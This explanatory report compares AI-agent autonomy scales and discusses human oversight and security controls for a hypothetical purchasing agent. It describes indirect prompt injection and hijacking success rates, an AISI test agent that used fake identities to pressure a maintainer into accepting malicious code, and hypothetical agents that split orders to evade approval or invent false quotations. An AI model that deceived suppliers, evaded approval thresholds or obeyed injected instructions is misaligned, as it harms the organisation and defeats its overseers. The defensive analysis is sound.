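*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also mixes capability into its autonomy scale, which has six levels for systems that do research. The paper states that the levels describe human intervention and do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. Yet a level 5 system has to identify important problems and create new concepts, so an unsupervised system that did mediocre research would not qualify. *Autonomy*, part of a guide from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States, is more consistent. Its six steps mostly describe who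 is in charge, from a fully manual process through "human as primary" and "machine as primary" to the machine alone.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts J3016 more carefully, warning that carrying it over to software "is not mechanical". It replaces a car's operating domain with the domain in which a policy is valid, and a safe stop with rollback, which means returning the system to an earlier stable state. Rollback works well for a database. The purchasing agent could perhaps cancel an order, but it could not unsend an email.

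The levels in this model also depend on how critical the actions are. At level 2 the system recommends actions and a person decides on them. At level 3 it carries out actions of low or moderate criticality and refers cases outside its domain to a person. At level 4 it also carries out highly critical actions within a bounded domain.

### The purchasing agent on six scales

| Scale | What it grades | Strict: every order needs approval | Loose: only orders above $5,000 |
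|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | Level 4 | Level 4 above $5,000, level 5 below |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy only | Independence from the principal | A.3 | A.4 |
| ISO/IEC | Whether the system can change its goal or domain | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Zhu and colleagues, by analogy | Who plans and supervises the work | L3 | L3 |
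| *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* | Which actions need a person's decision, by criticality | Level 2 | Level 3 |

Some of these placements are debatable, but the reasons for the disagreements are fairly clear. Raising the threshold from zero to $5,000 changes how often the manager decides, so it affects the agent's placement on scales that grade independence or how critical its unsupervised actions are. It does not change who plans the purchases, so the agent stays at L3 on the data-agent scale. Feng and colleagues' level also stays the same because the manager is still an approver. ISO/IEC's category does not change because the company still sets the goal and can stop the agent.

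The strict agent is at level 2, 3 or 4 depending on the scale, and its vendor could honestly advertise any of these levels. If the company's tender asked for "an agent no higher than level 3", the loose configuration would qualify under the AAM/5C model and by analogy with data agents, but not under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale or Feng and colleagues'. A contract that specifies a level therefore needs to name the scale.

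### Problems with a single level

Even with an agreed scale, one number covers many different actions. The purchasing agent searches catalogues and writes to suppliers without supervision, but pays only with approval. Rating the whole agent "level 4" describes how it handles payments but hides the fact that it sends emails unsupervised, and it could invent a quotation in one of them. The remedy is to give each kind of action its own level, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did for the functions of a machine. The resulting document would be longer, but an assessor could check it line by line.

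An agent can also change level in the middle of a task. SAE International applies a car's level to whichever feature is engaged at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 3 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. An agent's level could similarly be assigned to each action as it happens.

An agent's own choices, however, may determine which level applies. Buying 200 monitors at $140 each costs $28,000, so under the loose configuration the manager must approve the order. But an order for 35 monitors costs $4,900 and needs no approval, so the agent could buy all 200 without approval by placing five orders for 35 and one for 25. It might do this without trying to evade the manager, for example because a supplier offered faster delivery on small batches. The company can prevent this by having the payment system add up all the orders for one task, but only if someone has anticipated the problem.

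Delegation raises a different problem, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and this can be another AI agent. Suppose the purchasing agent assigns each supplier to a sub-agent, and each sub-agent asks the purchasing agent before it reserves stock. Each sub-agent is then at level 4 because it has an approver, even though no person has approved anything.

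The definition makes sense because engineers who combine agents need to know how they will interact. Feng and colleagues point out that a group of only level 1 agents would just wait for instructions. For human oversight, though, the relevant figure is the level relative to the nearest person. If a manager can only read the sub-agents' logs and shut them down, the sub-agents are at level 5 by that measure. A standard could require both figures. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale would need the same addition, because they also allow the principal to be another AI system.

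Finally, an agent's level indicates little about the stakes. Feng and colleagues give the example of two agents that try to generate revenue. The level 5 agent succeeds alone, while the level 4 agent succeeds only if a user clicks to approve one step. A test without a user would make the level 4 agent look much safer, but in practice the risks are similar. The stakes can also differ greatly between two level 5 agents, for example if one orders toner and the other signs office leases.

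Most replies to this objection add information to the level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, uses Feng and colleagues' five levels as one part of a wider risk assessment. The AAM/5C model includes criticality in the level itself, which keeps a single number but makes it harder to interpret. An agent might be at level 2 because its developers do not trust it, or because all its actions are too critical to leave to software.

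A profile with several dimensions is more informative, but agents with the same rating on a dimension can still differ. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, an agent with constrained impact in the physical world and one with intermediate impact through people are both rated E.3. They offer the matrix as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility might be worth adding. They also stress that an agent's profile can change over time. If the company gave the purchasing agent access to its payroll system, for example, the existing profile would immediately be out of date.

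The purchasing agent in its loose configuration might have the profile A.4, E.2, GC.3, G.2. This profile would fit both an agent that accepts the $140 offer and stops, and one that invents a rival quotation to get the price down to $135. Goal complexity comes closest to distinguishing them, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count a goal as more complex if the agent must achieve it without letting something else happen. A ban on false quotations would be such a constraint. But it would raise the rating of an agent that could meet the goal under the ban, even if that agent might still lie to a supplier.

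## Choosing the permitted level and the human oversight

After rating its purchasing agent on all of these scales, a company must still decide whether the agent may order toner without asking. To do so, it sets a permitted level, which is the highest autonomy level that an organisation allows an agent to use for a given task. The right level depends on what the agent can do, how much harm a mistake could cause and whether anyone could undo it. The company then has to decide who watches the agent, and that person needs a realistic chance of noticing when it goes wrong.

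Some tasks may not need an agent at all. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, suggests considering whether a repetitive process could be cut back or dropped instead. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would probably rule out an agent with a $30,000 payment account.

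### Capability sets a ceiling

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil makes the decision. The paper uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for what it is allowed to do.

| Step | Capability level (C) | Allowed level (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns results when called | Does one bounded task each time a person calls it |
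| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Gives advice, and people carry it out |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that a person has defined | Carries out a workflow under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed constraints, with no approval of single actions |
| 5 | Runs whole operations, monitors them and adapts | Makes decisions within authorised policies, with no human intervention |

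Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which caps the allowed level, so a C4 agent can have A4 at most. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the possible harm, how reversible the actions are, and who would be accountable. If not, they consider a lower level. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

ExxonMobil runs two systems at one level of autonomy below what their capability would support. One finds gaps in drilling data, diagnoses the cause and starts a repair job. Each of its sub-agents is only C3, but together they work from a goal, so Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4. They allow it A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but may only give advice (A2), because nobody can independently check its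 output or undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

The first of these cases shows that reversibility is hard to judge. Zheng and colleagues justify A3 partly by arguing that the repairs are reversible, but they also warn that a bad repair can introduce errors silently. An error that nobody notices for a month may still be technically reversible, but by then other people will have used the data.

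The ceiling also seems too strict for simple software. A monthly payroll program has low capability, so the ceiling would let it act only when a person calls it, yet companies let such programs run unattended because they are predictable.

The purchasing agent plans its own search from a goal, so it is roughly C4. At A3, each of its actions would have to be approved by a person, be reversible, or come with a way to limit the damage. Having a manager approve every order meets this requirement for orders. But nobody approves the agent's emails or can unsend them, so the company would have to add a safeguard, such as a check on any quotation the agent mentions.

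The $5,000 threshold in the loose configuration is a poor guide to whether a purchase can be reversed. The company can probably return $4,900 worth of toner, but it can't return $400 worth of business cards with the managing director's name misspelt. A better rule would let the agent buy returnable stock by itself and refer made-to-order items to the manager, whatever the price.

### Scoring the purchasing agent

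Zheng and colleagues leave the question of acceptable risk to whatever questionnaire an organisation already has. One candidate is Liu, Saxena and Asthana's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and the scores place it in a tier:

- **Tier 1 (low risk):** every dimension scores 1, and the average is below 1.5.
- **Tier 2 (medium risk):** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
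- **Tier 3 (high risk):** any dimension scores 3, or the user is only an observer.

The average score never changes the tier. If every score is 1, the average is 1, and a single 2 is enough for Tier 2. Apart from the separate autonomy rating, the tier is the highest score. Liu and colleagues want the tier to work nearly this way because they think no number of low scores should offset one serious risk.

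They also publish scores for a typical transaction agent, which can stand beside scores for the office purchasing agent.

| Dimension | Typical transaction agent | Purchasing agent | Reason for the purchasing agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 | It emails suppliers unasked, but a manager can step in |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | It decides only about its own purchases |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | 2 | Quotation, reservation and order build on each other |
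| Action authority | 1 | 2 or 3 | 2 if a manager approves every order; 3 if it completes small orders itself |
| System reach | 1 | 3 | It uses suppliers' systems |
| Blast radius | 1 | 2 | A bad order affects a department's budget |
| Persistence | 2 | 2 | It remembers the current task |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | The company can cancel some orders, but not emails |
| Control authority | 1 | 1 | It supervises no other agents |
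| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | It sees confidential prices and budgets |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | 2 | It combines several suppliers' quotations |
| Data egress paths | 1 | 3 | Its emails and order forms leave the company |
| **Total** | **15** | **24 or 25** | |
| **Average** | **1.25** | **2.00 or 2.08** | |
| **Tier** | **2** | **3** | |

Some of the difference is a matter of judgment, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective. But one score in their own example looks wrong. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, yet give the typical one a 1 for action authority, the rubric's score for "read-only or advisory" agents. Full authority to execute transactions scores a 3. Correcting this would raise the total only from 15 to 17, but would move the agent to Tier 3.

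The purchasing agent is in Tier 3 under both configurations because its suppliers are third parties, regardless of how many orders the manager approves. The controls recommended for this tier are extensive for an agent that buys toner. They include outside validation and continuous monitoring, and the board may have to approve the agent before it starts work.

The tier also doesn't help much with choosing a level. If the company found Tier 3 unacceptable and moved the agent down from A4 to A3, or even to A2, the score for system reach would stay at 3 as long as the agent used suppliers' websites. The separate scores are more useful because action authority falls when a manager has to approve orders, and reversibility improves if the company restricts the agent to returnable goods.

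### What official guidance asks of the overseer

On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). The NCSC wants organisations to work out how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose controls, and to keep reassessing whether that autonomy is proportionate to the risk they are willing to take.

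According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the advice describes three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", a person approves actions before they happen. With a human "on the loop", a person monitors the agent and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", nobody reviews what the agent does. One agent can combine them. In its strict configuration, the purchasing agent has a human in the loop for orders, but it has a human on the loop for emails only if someone reads them.

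For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight backed by technical controls, with real-time monitoring and named people responsible for the agent. The agent's instructions should state when it must stop and ask. On long tasks, the operator may need to repeat important instructions, because agent software often condenses its record of earlier work and can lose a constraint. Turner also reports a suggestion that the agent run during office hours at first, and work overnight or at weekends only once the controls have proved effective.

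This is more permissive than the joint advice of May 2026, which the NCSC also signed. That advice would limit agents to low-risk tasks. The NCSC's own guidance from around that time also recommended that organisations "start small", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The August advice is for organisations whose agents already have significant autonomy, some with access to live systems.

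Singapore's framework focuses more on the person who approves. IMDA asks organisations to set checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database its task does not involve. Approval requests should be short and give enough context for a decision. Organisations should also train approvers to recognise common failures, and audit whether their oversight still works. For the purchasing agent, a good request would show the price, the alternatives the agent rejected and the cancellation terms, rather than a forty-page log of emails.

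Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants but not buying computer monitors, so the same company could have one agent that falls under Article 14 and another that doesn't.

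Article 14 is also unusual in calling for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output instead of checking it. But being aware of a bias does little to remove it. None of the three documents limits how many requests one person may handle in an hour or sets the share of bad actions that person must catch. An assessor would need figures like these to fail a company for weak oversight.

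### Stopping a half-finished order

ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) has the concepts for working out what a halt "in a safe state" would mean for a purchase. A system is controllable if it shows its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. The controller can be a person or another external system, so controllability makes human oversight possible without guaranteeing it.

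Suppose the purchasing agent has reserved monitors with three suppliers and submitted an order for 200 to one of them, but has received no confirmation. The manager then learns that the company has frozen spending, and presses stop.

First the manager has to know what state the purchase is in. ISO/IEC recommends that designers define states, such as "stock reserved", "order submitted" and "order confirmed", that mean something to the business, last long enough to test and are visible to qualified people, for instance in a log. An unconfirmed order may or may not exist, and the specification classes uncertain states as unsafe. If the manager assumed the order had failed and placed it again after the freeze, both orders could go through, for a total of 400 monitors.

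Engineers can partly prevent this with what the specification calls an atomic operation, which a system performs either completely or not at all. The company can make its own bookkeeping work this way, so that no order goes out without a matching entry in the budget, but it can't do the same for a supplier's website.

Next, control has to pass to the manager. The outgoing controller releases a set of "control points", the parts of the system through which someone can control it, and the incoming controller takes them over. A button that only halts the model would give the manager very little control, because the three reservations would remain active. The manager also needs a way to cancel them, which probably means log-ins to the suppliers' accounts.

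The cost of control includes the time and other resources it takes, as well as its external effects. In this case, the manager might spend half an hour reading emails and phoning suppliers, in addition to paying any cancellation fees. Cancelling also can't undo everything, since a supplier may have turned away another customer to hold the stock. The specification recommends careful thought about irreversible side effects and gives manufacturing as an example, but purchasing has them too.

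The specification also covers verification, including functional tests of the controls. Testers could run simulated purchases, press stop in each state, and check whether a manager who has not been following the task can find out what is outstanding and cancel it in time. Regulation No. 157 sets figures for the equivalent handover in a car. The company would have to choose its own figures for the purchasing agent, such as 20 minutes from pressing stop to having no open reservations.

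The NCSC gives slightly different advice on halting agents. It advises that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" immediately, if necessary by cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the underlying model. That is the right response to an agent that is sending false quotations, but it also prevents the agent from cancelling the reservations it has made. A company that stops an agent because it no longer trusts it would not want it to handle the cancellations anyway. The routine that releases reservations should therefore run outside the agent, so that it still works after the agent is cut off.

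### Whether people catch the mistakes

All of these arrangements assume that the overseer will notice a problem, but experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt this. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. Professionals with more at stake might do better.

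The more familiar worry with AI agents is approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests start approving them without reading them. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. The high rate could reflect fatigue, but careful users would also approve most requests if the agent mostly asked for sensible things. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many of the requests should have been refused.

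The company could test its approval step by planting a few bad orders among the requests sent to the manager, with the payment system set to block them. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of real luggage. If the manager approved four of ten planted orders, the company would learn that its approval step was weak, although ten orders are too few to estimate the manager's error rate precisely.

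As Claude Code users gain experience, they appear to move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in, or, in the NCSC's terms, from in the loop to on the loop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run with all its actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

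That may well be a sensible way to use limited attention. The figures do not establish that it is safe, because they count interruptions but do not measure whether people interrupted at the right moments or missed more serious problems. People who stay with a product for hundreds of sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Programmers can usually restore yesterday's code, so the same habit may be less suitable for payments, which are harder to reverse.

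People sometimes stop an agent that is trying hard to get past them. During cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent with internet access tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who spotted the code and refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The case is encouraging for human review, but open-source maintainers are used to being wary of code from strangers. A manager reviewing orders from the company's own agent has less reason to be suspicious, and an agent that can invent a rival quotation for a supplier could put the same quotation in an approval request.

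Software can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, a model that judges whether each action goes beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. Nobody knows how many of those 52 a tired user would have approved, but an assessor can at least measure a classifier's error rate. A company could have its manager review only the actions that the classifier flags.

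### What organisations say they do

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects voluntary reports from organisations that develop or use advanced AI, under a code of conduct from Japan's G7 presidency. In *Governing agentic AI*, Russo and Choi (2026) analysed 31 of these reports in December. They found that 26 of the organisations build or deploy agents. Of those, 20 described specific practices for identifying agents' risks, and 16 explained how their risk management covers agents throughout a system's life.

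Only eight of the 26 described assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, memory, data and connections as well as the model. This figure matters more, since it was mainly the purchasing agent's connections to suppliers that raised its TrustX scores. Size does not seem to be the obstacle, as one of the organisations that Russo and Choi quote is a micro-enterprise that checks what each tool "could do without human action".

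The OECD also interviewed practitioners for *Agentic AI in organisations*, published in September 2026. According to a Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), none of the 25 organisations said it had deployed agents with unrestricted autonomy. They typically limited the scope of the work and required a person's approval for irreversible actions such as payments and deleting data. The OECD had approached 74 organisations, and those that agreed to talk may well be more careful than the rest. Both sets of findings also rely on managers' descriptions of their policies, so a company can truthfully report that a person approves every payment even if that person approves them all in one batch.

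### The case for refusing full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues would rule out the top level. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they argue that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control, and that full autonomy, where a system can write and run its own code beyond any preset constraints, adds too much risk for its benefits. They recommend keeping agents under some human control. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by comparing the different systems.

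The example shows that people can catch errors a system's designers did not foresee, which supports human oversight where a mistake would be catastrophic. It is weaker support for a general ban on full autonomy, which would also forbid low-stakes systems such as Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft.

The evidence on approval also weakens the case for a ban, though perhaps less than it first appears to. If a manager approves nearly everything, keeping a human in the loop adds delay and gives little protection. In some work even a short delay is harmful, such as when software has to cut off an intruder in a company's network. But a reviewer who catches only half of the serious errors still halves the number that get through. Requiring approval also makes developers build in a point where somebody can stop the agent, which full autonomy removes.

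The frameworks that companies use are less absolute. Liu and colleagues put any agent whose user is only an observer in Tier 3, which calls for their most rigorous controls. They say that Mitchell and colleagues' paper argues for a course of action but offers no repeatable way to classify agents. Zheng and colleagues allow A5 but say it needs much stronger justification, and they expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3. The practical difference is small for an office that buys monitors, because the task doesn't need an agent that nobody can interrupt.

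There is a larger difference between refusing to permit such agents and refusing to develop them. A permitted level binds only the organisation that sets it, whereas a ban on development would have to apply to everyone with a capable model, because a developer who has one can often remove the approval steps from the software around it in an afternoon. The company can decline to run a fully autonomous purchasing agent, but it cannot control whether a supplier uses a fully autonomous agent to answer its emails.

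## Writing security requirements for agents

An AI agent that handles a company's purchasing has to read replies from whoever answers its emails, holds log-ins to suppliers' accounts, and can place orders. Most older software does only one or two of these things. For example, a spam filter reads text from strangers but cannot spend money, while a payroll program can move money but reads only the company's own records. An agent that does all three gives strangers a way to influence how it uses its log-ins, so it needs security rules that older software did not.

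### Instructions hidden in data

In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text that an AI model will mistake for an instruction. The model receives the company's instructions and a supplier's email as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which parts are instructions to follow. An attacker with access to the agent can type the text in directly. Others can put it in an email, web page or document that the agent will read, without any employee having to click on anything. NIST calls this second method indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking.

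Databases once had a similar weakness, because attackers could type database commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data separately. Nobody has found an equally dependable separation for language models, although developers train them to prioritize the operator's instructions and add filters to detect attacks.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how NIST staff measured the success rate of agent hijacking in January 2025. They used AgentDojo, a free test environment that simulates office software, a travel service, a bank and a chat system. In each test, the agent works on a user's task and encounters data where the testers have planted an attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet,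 then a leading model. A red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) wrote new attacks, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time.

The agent had not changed, so the 11% mostly reflected how weak the old attacks were. This makes it hard to write a test method. If a standard fixed its list of attacks, developers would train against the list, and scores would improve more than security did. A better standard would require new attacks on each model, but then assessors whose red teams differed in skill could give the same agent different scores.

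When NIST's staff repeated attacks 25 times, the average success rate also rose, from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all of the attacks would eventually have worked, so some tasks must have been much harder to hijack than others.

Those figures are now out of date. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with about 272,000 attempts against 13 newer models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and no model resisted them all. These rates average over strong and weak attempts, so they aren't directly comparable with the 81% success rate of the red team's best attack. NIST has also found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to be more vulnerable than leading American ones.

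An agent that obeys only 0.5% of hostile emails would still obey about five if it read 1,000 of them in a year. Better training may lower the rate further, but a permanent fix looks unlikely. NIST (2026) has published a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating defences. Writers of security requirements should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed, and limit what a hijacked agent can reach.

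### One purchase, step by step

An agent with too much access can do damage even without an attacker. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a team that hurriedly launches a procurement agent on an existing account with broad permissions. Within two weeks, the agent has placed orders that exceed its authority and renewed contracts at outdated prices. It has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically. The records are a mixture of chat traces and tool logs, and the company needs a forensic investigation to find out what happened.

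To avoid this, the company could give its purchasing agent a separate control for each stage of buying the 200 monitors. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) gives a similar stage-by-stage example for an agent that processes invoices. Most of the specifications already exist, because companies have long managed access for people and ordinary software. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) lists six that might suit agents.

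**Identity.** The agent needs its own credentials. If it used the manager's log-in, nobody could tell from the records which of them had ordered the monitors. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that people already routinely share credentials with agents, and that agents on employees' own computers often run under the employees' accounts. The agent could get its identity through SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs. SPIFFE's companion software, SPIRE, checks a program before issuing it an identity. Another standard, SCIM, can create the agent's accounts across the company's systems.

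**Delegated authority.** An agent's identity shows which agent is making a request, but not whether anyone has authorised it. OpenID Connect confirms that the manager has logged in, and OAuth 2.0 lets the manager give the agent limited permission without sharing a password. The agent receives a token, a digital pass that it presents with each request. An extension to OAuth can record in the token both the agent and the manager it acts for. If a supplier later disputes the order, the company can show who authorised what.

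**Least privilege.** A token may still permit too much. A typical permission, such as "create orders", would let the agent order a company car as well as a monitor. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, can specify a narrower permission, such as ordering only monitors, from four named suppliers, for up to $30,000, until Friday. A separate policy server could check each request against these terms. NGAC, an access-control standard, offers a way to write such policies, and the AuthZEN specification standardises how other software requests decisions from the server.

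If the agent assigns each supplier to a sub-agent, a sub-agent that only asks for prices should not inherit the authority to place orders. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would carry the details of the original authorisation from one program to the next so that each can receive less authority than the last.

Tokens can also leak. An ordinary token works for anybody who presents it. A protocol called DPoP ties the token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. But DPoP is little help against hijacking, because a hijacked agent still has the key.

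Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, because nobody knows in advance everything the agent will need. Halfway through the purchase, for example, the agent may need to check delivery dates with a freight company. Booth and colleagues leave this problem as an open question. The manager could approve each new permission, but that risks approval fatigue, which NIST compares to an attack on log-in systems in which criminals send someone authentication requests until the person accepts one. AI developers are working on "flight plans", in which the user approves a sequence of actions in advance. A plan would reduce the number of requests, but the manager would have to read it more carefully than any single request.

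**Tool access.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how an agent discovers and uses tools such as a supplier's catalogue. Its maintainers issued a new specification in July 2026. MCP uses OAuth for authorisation, and since 2025 it has required a server to reject tokens intended for a different server, so a token for one supplier's catalogue should not give access to another's. However, authorisation was optional in the 2025 versions, so a vendor could claim to support MCP without providing this protection. A buyer would need to require it explicitly in the contract.

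MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets a tool ask the manager for more information, such as a preferred delivery date. A malicious tool could use it to ask for a password. NIST points out that MCP's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but the warning does not prevent it. MCP also does not check whether a request is sensible, so it would transmit an order for 20,000 monitors just as it would an order for 200.

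**Spending cap.** A payment mandate is a digitally signed record of what a person has authorised an agent to buy. Google proposed a system of mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. If the manager is available at the time of purchase, they sign the final basket. Otherwise, they sign conditions in advance, such as 200 monitors for no more than $30,000 by Friday, and others can check the agent's order against them. If a hijacked agent changed the limit to $300,000, the signature would no longer match.

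The signature protects the wording of the mandate, so the wording has to be right. The spending limit should include delivery charges, and someone has to keep a running total. If two suppliers each accepted the same $30,000 mandate without checking what the other had charged, the agent could spend $60,000.

A larger gap is that the suppliers have to take part. If one of them accepts orders by email and invoices afterwards, the agent could write "please send 200 monitors on account" and commit the company to $28,000 without using a token or mandate. The company would need to tell its suppliers in writing that it will not honour emailed orders, or have its mail server hold the agent's messages to that supplier.

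**Log.** The log should connect the order with the agent, the manager and the permission that the agent used. Booth and colleagues list six specifications, none of which is a logging standard, and ask how agents could record both their actions and their "intent" in a tamper-proof way. Actions are fairly easy to log, because the payment system and the suppliers can keep their own records, but intent is much harder. The only direct evidence of it is what the model writes about its reasons, which may be wrong, and tamper-proof storage would preserve any error.

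**Revocation.** Once the monitors arrive, the agent no longer needs permission to buy them. SCIM can remove its accounts, and its tokens will expire. But if a token lasts an hour and the supplier doesn't check whether it has been revoked, a hijacked agent could keep ordering for up to an hour after the manager withdraws permission. Revocation also can't retrieve price lists the agent has already downloaded.

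The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that identity systems do not yet offer control as detailed as people and agents expect, and it listed weak revocation as one of the risks. The company could probably assemble the controls for its own systems today, but extending them to four suppliers would depend on software it does not run.

### What NIST has produced so far

NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to help industry develop agent standards and promote US leadership in international standards bodies, to support open-source protocols, and to advance research on agent security and identity. NIST presents the lack of confidence in agents as partly an economic problem, warning that without reliable agents that can work together, innovators may face a fragmented market and slow adoption.

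The identity concept paper was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April. It proposed a project that would build working examples from commercial products and publish a guide to reproducing them. The examples would be agents for office staff, cybersecurity and software development. The initial work would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, because the paper focused on businesses that can control and monitor the agents they use. The project might therefore cover the company's purchasing agent but not a supplier's agent that replies to its emails.

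By December 2026, the project had led to two blog posts. The first, from August, describes poor practices that companies should avoid. The second, Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on 27 October. NIST also plans an online collection of resources and further publications.

NIST's security overlays could eventually have more force. SP 800-53 is its catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies use to protect their systems. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. The catalogue's control on least privilege, for example, already covers programs that act on behalf of users. An overlay for agents could explain how to apply that control when the program chooses its own next step.

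NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems, along with overlays for generative AI, predictive AI and developers. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. It had not released a draft of either agent overlay by 20 October 2026, when it changed "AI" to "SI" in the project's name. Fourteen months is not unusual for a standards project, but it is a long wait for companies already using agents.

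On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026). *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. It also describes ways to reduce the damage. According to NIST (2026), this edition concentrates on agents and has a new index of the attacks that affect them. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December 2026.

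The index should help people who write requirements. If a contract requires only that "the agent shall resist prompt injection", the vendor and the buyer are left to argue about what counts. If it cites specific entries in the index, they can at least agree on which attacks to test. However, the draft is a vocabulary and does not state how often an agent may fail.

### OWASP, China and the ITU

OWASP, the non-profit security community, published a list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Agent goal hijack comes first, followed by tool misuse and abuse of identities and privileges. The other risks include poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, failures that spread from one agent to another, and rogue agents.

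If the other controls work, an attacker who hijacked the purchasing agent could waste up to $30,000 at four approved suppliers and send them damaging emails, but could not send money to a new bank account or read the payroll. *OWASP ASI01 — Agent Goal Hijack* (2026), a guide from the security company Adversa AI, is therefore too pessimistic when it describes a successful hijack as a total loss of control over the system.

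OWASP's list also covers some damage that involves no attacker. Its entry on tool misuse includes agents that stay within their privileges but use a legitimate tool unsafely, for example by deleting valuable data. This comes closer than most security guidance to addressing how an agent pursues its goal. But the entry is a warning, and companies still have to decide what counts as unsafe.

The list also promotes "least agency", which means avoiding autonomy that a task does not need. While least privilege would limit which suppliers the purchasing agent can use, least agency might lead the company to order toner with a simple script instead, since the office buys the same cartridges every month and nothing needs negotiating. The script would not read emails, so instructions hidden in them could not affect its orders.

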